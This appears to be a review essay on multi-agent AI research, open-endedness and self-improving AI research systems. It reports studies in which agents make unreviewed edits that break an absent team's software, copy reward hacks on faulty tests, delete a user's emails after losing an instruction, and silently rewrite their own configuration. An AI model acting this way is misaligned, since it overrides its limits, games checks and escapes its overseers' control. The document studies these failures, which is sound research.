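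### Favours that harm someone else

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested a milder kind of unwanted cooperation in *The Helpful Agent Problem*. Two agents worked on separate tasks in shared software, each in charge of its own files. A reviewer was supposed to approve any change one agent needed to the other's files, but the researchers made the reviewer unavailable. Nobody had told the agents to help each other, and they had no shared reward.

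In the researchers' own test, FavorBench, at least one agent made an unreviewed change for the other in 58.8% of runs. In a version based on real software projects, the figure was 95%. Some FavorBench tasks were traps in which the obvious change would break an absent team's work. On these tasks, 43.7% of the favours harmed the absent team, although a safe alternative always existed.

Hammond and colleagues count any unwanted cooperation between AI systems as collusion. By that definition these agents colluded, though not in the usual sense, since they discussed the changes openly and had nothing against the absent team. Their motive makes little difference to the team with the broken software.

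In FavorBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5's favours harmed the absent team in at most 1.4% of trap cases, compared with 42.5% to 75.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, depending on the warm-up tasks. But in the real software projects, Claude did favours instead of waiting for the reviewer on 89% of tasks, the most of any model.

Choudhury and colleagues also tried several remedies with GPT-6 Luna. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours from 86% of tasks to 61%. Agents still volunteered to help, and their favours were just as harmful as before. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required stopped the favours completely, but the agents that needed help failed all their tasks. Showing agents what their earlier changes had broken was a better compromise. On trap tasks, it reduced the harmful share of favours from 43.9% to 20.7%, while agents did slightly more favours than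 before. That share is still high, though, and the feedback arrives only after something has broken.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can also learn bad habits from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. He ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The rules forbade cheating, and agents could report the fault.

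Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the other experiments, but in these teams the agents started cheating on their own. A third of them cheated in the first round, before there was any work to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

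The most convincing evidence comes from experiments that kept the cheat the same and changed only its label. Agents copied it much more often when the record marked it as accepted than when it was rejected or unlabelled, so they seem to have taken acceptance as permission. But even after an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that the record also gave them a method that worked. They resemble the agent that followed its expert round the wrong circuit. If culture is to make self-improving AI safer, as Hughes has argued it can, agents will need some way to tell which habits are worth copying.

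It is less clear whether the habit lasts. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

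Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every other model Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one. But Vaid cites another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially when they came early. In teams with one cheater and no labels on the work, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it has passed hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

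## Open-endedness, its safety and AI that does research

Agents that learn alongside each other can pick up bad habits, but they also keep changing the problems that the others have to solve. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and two colleagues argued that AI researchers should make use of these changing problems.

They start with a person playing Go alone. With only black stones, the best way to surround territory is to place them along the edge of the board, and a player who has found this out has nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white, the same game has occupied millions of people for thousands of years. The authors thought much of AI research was in the same position as the lone player. Agents mastered whatever environment researchers built, so researchers had to keep building new ones by hand. The authors call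 this bottleneck the "problem problem".

Their proposed solution is the *autocurriculum*, a sequence of challenges that learners create for each other as they adapt. When one player finds a better strategy, its opponent's old strategy stops working, and the first player must then respond to whatever the opponent tries next. Cooperation can also create new challenges. For example, a village that overfishes may introduce fines, and then has to decide who will do the unpopular work of imposing them.

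However, progress is not guaranteed. Players of rock-paper-scissors can cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever. Programs that learn by playing against themselves can also cycle if they forget how to beat their older versions, so designers usually keep a varied set of old versions as opponents. Leibo and his co-authors suggest that humans escaped such cycles because human culture has an exceptionally long memory. They leave open whether autocurricula can produce enough variety to solve the problem problem.

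Hughes also worked on two systems that put related ideas into practice. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Wheelwright and colleagues, 2018), groups of agents grew when they earned more reward, and the changing competition pushed agents to try strategies they would not otherwise have reached. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by a DeepMind team, introduced an agent called AdA. It trained in a simulated 3D world with over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, and the training software kept picking tasks at the edge of AdA's abilities. Many tasks had hidden rules, such as which two objects turn into a third when they come close. AdA learned to discover these rules by experiment within minutes, about as fast as people.

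### A definition that depends on the observer

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues tried to define precisely what it means for a system to keep producing interesting things. Hughes and Dennis contributed equally, and all eight authors were at Google DeepMind.

In their definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, research papers or strategies for a game. An observer studies the artifacts so far and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t*, and let E stand for the average over any randomness. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

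Novelty: for all *t* and all *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

Learnability: for all *T* and all *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

Novelty means that there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict from what the observer knows now. Learnability means that seeing more of the history makes any given future artifact easier to predict.

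A simple error function that meets both conditions is ℓ(*t*, *T*) = *T* − *t*. Suppose, to use the authors' example, that a student is reading another lab's papers in order. After 10 papers, the student's error is 2 for the 12th paper and 10 for the 20th. After 15 papers, the error for the 20th has fallen to 5. Reading more makes any particular future paper less surprising, but there are always more surprising papers further ahead.

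A television showing random static is not open-ended. The observer gradually learns how often each shade appears, but after that no frame is harder to predict than any other, so the static stops being novel. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, each one may be a surprise, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next, so the sequence is not learnable.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo counts as open-ended, at least for expert players. The artifacts are the successive versions of the program during training. Experts find its moves surprising and get better by studying them, while later versions keep finding ways to win. A perfect player would learn nothing new from AlphaGo, and an average player would at some point stop being able to learn from it. A system can also be open-ended without exploring everything. Other researchers found strategies, simple enough for amateurs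 to learn, that beat rebuilt versions of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero.

Hughes and colleagues call AdA open-ended with a time horizon of one month, because its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

Their argument that large models trained on a fixed dataset are not open-ended is less convincing. They compare such a model to static, because an observer who has learned the patterns in the training data has nothing left to learn from the model. But no human could learn the patterns in much of the internet, and they say humans are the observers who matter most. They concede that a model may seem open-ended to people because people forget, but reply that its limits show up in narrower tasks such as planning. That reply depends on how good models were at the time, and it could stop being true without any change to the definition.

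The novelty condition also sets no minimum size for the surprises. If the student's errors for successive future papers were 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, always rising but never reaching 2, the lab would still count as novel even after its work had almost stopped getting more surprising. The learnability condition is stricter, because every additional artifact the student sees has to lower its error. The authors suggest a looser version in which the error may occasionally rise.

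### Does superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" uses the term "artificial superhuman intelligence" for AI that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. It argues that people and societies build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so an AI that outdoes people must be capable of it too. The strength of this argument depends on which tasks are included. If invention has to be one of them, the conclusion follows almost from the definition, but otherwise an AI could be better than any human at diagnosis, programming and proving theorems without ever opening up a new field.

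The next step in the argument is that inventions must be learnable as well as novel. But a superhuman AI might make discoveries that no human could follow, and then it would not be open-ended for us. Hughes and colleagues accept this, and say that superhuman intelligence will interest people only as far as they can learn to understand it. Their definition allows other observers, including the AI itself, so they could still say that a superhuman AI must be open-ended for some observer. People would then have no assurance that they could understand its discoveries. The argument better describes the superhuman AI people should want than every kind that could exist.

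Hughes and his co-authors also argue that training on ever larger fixed datasets won't be enough. They expected progress from scaling alone to plateau soon, partly because good data was running out. Their deeper reason is that invention involves trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting, and people seldom record all of this. They allow that a suitable dataset could exist, but think nobody is likely to collect it efficiently in advance. One objection is that real models don't depend on a fixed dataset. Developers retrain them on new data, including their conversations with people, and a model can recombine ideas from a prompt. Hughes and his co-authors raise both points themselves and treat them as hints about how to make models open-ended. Developers have since also trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so recent progress is weak evidence of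 how far passive data alone would have gone.

Finally, they argue that language models supply what earlier open-ended systems lacked. A program that searches for new things in a broad domain mostly finds useless ones. A language model has learned from human writing what people find interesting, so it can suggest variations and pick out the promising ones, while another algorithm tests them and feeds back the results. FunSearch, for example, used a language model to evolve computer programs and found new results in mathematics. They thought only a few steps might remain. But a model trained on past work may reject ideas that look dull now and turn out to matter later.

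By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The solutions are new and people can learn from them, which fits the thesis well. But people posed these problems, often decades earlier, so the systems had not shown that they could keep finding good questions on their own.

Some systems do choose their own questions. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, which generates ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. One of the system's papers passed peer review, according to UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026). Passing peer review is much easier than posing a problem that occupies a field for decades. In June, ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) still treated as unsettled whether such systems can infer new rules or only find simple consequences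 of what they have already seen.

Self-improving systems can also end up like the lone Go player. Some agents rewrite their own code and keep the changes that raise their test scores. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that their improvement usually slows or stalls once they have learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. So AI can apparently become superhuman at solving problems well before it can pose its own, which makes "essential" in the title of Hughes's paper too strong unless superhuman intelligence includes posing problems.

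### Keeping discoveries learnable by people

Hughes and colleagues devote a section to safety, and write that people should not be striving to build a powerful open-ended system with the problems they describe. Such a system might discover something dangerous, such as a new toxin. The risk grows if it can act in the world, because open-ended search explores aggressively and the system may try harmful actions to learn their effects.

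People would also have trouble steering an open-ended system, because it often has no clear objective and is unpredictable by design. With an ordinary reinforcement learner, designers can change the reward. People cannot ask about a discovery they don't know exists, so the system would have to alert them to unexpected and important results. Society would have to adapt its rules quickly as new technologies appeared. Two systems that worked well separately might also interact so badly that both stopped producing anything new.

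The paper's most distinctive claim is that discoveries must remain learnable by people. Overseers have to understand at least part of what a system produces to judge whether it is safe. If they can't, the system is no longer open-ended for them either, so it loses its usefulness as well as its safety. The paper therefore favours systems that explain their work or even aim to teach the people observing them.

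This gives developers a good reason to care about explanation, but learnability does not make a discovery safe. A chemist could fully understand a recipe for a new nerve agent. Developers might also keep running a system that nobody understands if it makes enough money, even though the definition would no longer count it as open-ended for humans.

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2025), Sheth, Wehner and colleagues adopt the 2024 definition and draw a more worrying conclusion from it. If later artifacts are always harder to predict, a safety check today may reveal little about what the system will produce next year. They express this as an estimated risk that is below an acceptable threshold for one artifact but above it for a later one. Safety testing would therefore have to continue for as long as the system runs.

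Their 2026 version gives examples from OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. One user had told it to ask before acting, but the agent lost this instruction when its working memory filled up, and it began deleting the user's emails. Another agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither agent is open-ended in the strict sense, but once an agent rewrites its own instructions, earlier checks on it are no longer reliable.

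Sheth and colleagues overstate parts of their case. Unpredictable artifacts do not always mean unpredictable harm. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's next move, for example, but it will be a legal one. Limits on what a system may do can work even when its discoveries are surprising, and Sheth and colleagues recommend such limits, along with a cap on how much each artifact may differ from the last. They also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must make the third worse. They illustrate this trilemma but don't prove it, and a carelessly built system could presumably be improved on all three.

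### Self-improvement, culture and people

Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, which then does the same. In a talk in June 2025, Hughes proposed an AI that would invent theories, write experiments to test them and use the results to improve itself. He also argued that culture could help make this safe, according to Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), a summary published by an investment firm. He said that education, institutions and norms guide how children use their growing abilities, so people are not afraid of raising them. AI systems that take part in human culture may likewise be safer than systems isolated in a lab. The summary adds that this needs visibility, control and aligned incentives, which nobody can guarantee today, but does not make clear whether this caveat came from Hughes.

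Culture restrains people who are cleverer or stronger than their neighbours, but people take many years to grow up, and they can't make thousands of copies of themselves or redesign their own brains. Institutions that cope with a new human generation every few decades might not cope with a new generation of AI every few months. Culture can also spread bad habits, as it did among the agents that copied their teammates' cheating. Sheth and colleagues argue against the hope that groups of AI systems will regulate themselves, because coordination in a controlled experiment is not evidence of safety outside it.

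Weston and Foerster (2025), both Meta researchers, would rather keep people involved in the research itself. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, they argue that developers should build AI to work with human researchers at every stage, from choosing a problem to analysing the results, and test how well it does so. They do not address Hughes's view directly. Foerster also co-wrote an early paper on The AI Scientist, but here he and Weston want AI to improve research quality rather than automate the production of papers.

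They claim this would be both safer and faster than autonomous self-improvement. The safety argument is stronger, since people who take part in each step have more chances to notice a wrong turn and are more likely to keep understanding the work, as Hughes and his co-authors want. The claim about speed depends on people and AI being good at different things. Weston and Foerster expect AI to surpass people in more and more areas, and once it does, waiting for a person will slow the work down. A company in a race would then be tempted to stop waiting. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called co-improvement "a sensible goal which may be hard to achieve".

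### Faraday and the replication of research

Faraday, the agent that Inherent released in August 2026, works on questions that other researchers have already answered. Hughes and Louis Kirsch are joint last authors on the paper about it.

The task set, Replica, contains 310 figures from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. The agent gets the paper with one results figure blacked out, and has one hour to reproduce the figure using a seventh of a powerful graphics chip. Many of the original experiments are too big to run within these limits, so the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the same claim. Papers also leave out details and failed attempts, which the agent has to work out by experiment. Inherent therefore sees replication as practice for original research.

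Faraday is a fairly small language model with 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It can hand coding work to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which by one estimate is nearly 200 times larger. Inherent trained Faraday by reinforcement learning. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric without seeing the original figure. GPT-5.5 then had ten minutes to inspect the code and, if necessary, rerun it. The reward was the average of five scores between 0 and 1, which GPT-5.5 gave for how closely the new figure matched the original, how well it supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper described, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether the agent was honest.

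On 68 held-out tasks, Faraday scored 6% higher on average than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5 working alone. It beat both on 60% of these tasks. Inherent also reports a 73% win rate, but on the 242 tasks Faraday had trained on. The held-out tasks are a demanding test because they come from scientific applications, while the training tasks were all from machine learning. Newer models have since replaced both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

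GPT-5.5 was Faraday's tool, its rival and the judge. If GPT-5.5 scores code like its own more highly, this could have hurt Claude, but it would hardly explain why Faraday beat GPT-5.5. A bigger worry is that Faraday was trained to score well with this judge, and its rivals were not. Inherent partly addressed this by rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times using the judge's feedback, which barely narrowed the gap. But instructions can't teach a model as much as training can, so some of Faraday's lead may still come from having learned what this judge scores highly.

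Inherent also compared the judge with human experts, using tasks on which it disagreed most with a simpler judge. The judge and the experts put only about 60% of pairs in the same order, when guessing would give 50%. This is an agreement of 0.19 on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The experts' agreement with each other was only 0.30, so these cases were hard for people too. In another study, experts preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, but Inherent had picked cases in which the judge strongly favoured Faraday. Inherent acknowledges that this doesn't show people would prefer Faraday on average.

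Individual attempts show more clearly what Faraday learned. One figure showed that a neural network could learn to produce a regular rhythm. When training failed, Faraday's coding tool tried to set the network's values directly, which would have produced the right figure without any learning. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. In another task, Claude's best attempt supplied a ready-made library of skills, although the experiment was meant to test whether an agent could acquire them.

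Inherent also tried 20 invented tasks, each of which changed either the data or the claim in an existing paper. The judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of them, though nobody had compared the judge's preferences with people's on such tasks. Even for these tasks, Claude had made up the questions. The Next Web describes Faraday's purpose as working out which questions are worth asking, but the August results do not test that.

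For safety, Inherent chose computer-based tasks that it thought unlikely to cause harm, and limited Faraday's time and computing power. Faraday had internet access but no laboratory equipment. Inherent also describes the results as a weaker model successfully overseeing a stronger one. The network example supports this to some extent, since Faraday caught and corrected a shortcut. But GPT-5.5 was working as a tool on its assigned task, and a deceptive model would be much harder to supervise.

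Inherent also hopes that judging a whole piece of work afterwards will leave less room for cheating than a fixed test. Faraday took fewer shortcuts in the examples Inherent describes, but its overall score for scientific integrity only matched Claude's. Inherent says it doesn't yet know whether the approach reduces cheating at a larger scale.

The company's ambitions go well beyond replication. *The Race for Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post by Aaron Rosenberg for Inherent's investor Radical Ventures, describes Inherent's mission as building AI that recursively improves itself to discover new knowledge. According to Radical Ventures, Inherent chief executive Tantum Collins argues that the main bottleneck to doing this safely is the organisation around the model. In its August announcement, Inherent wrote that Faraday's improvements "compound through the entire company" while people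 stay firmly in the loop. It did not specify which decisions people would still make, or what it would do if they could no longer follow the research.
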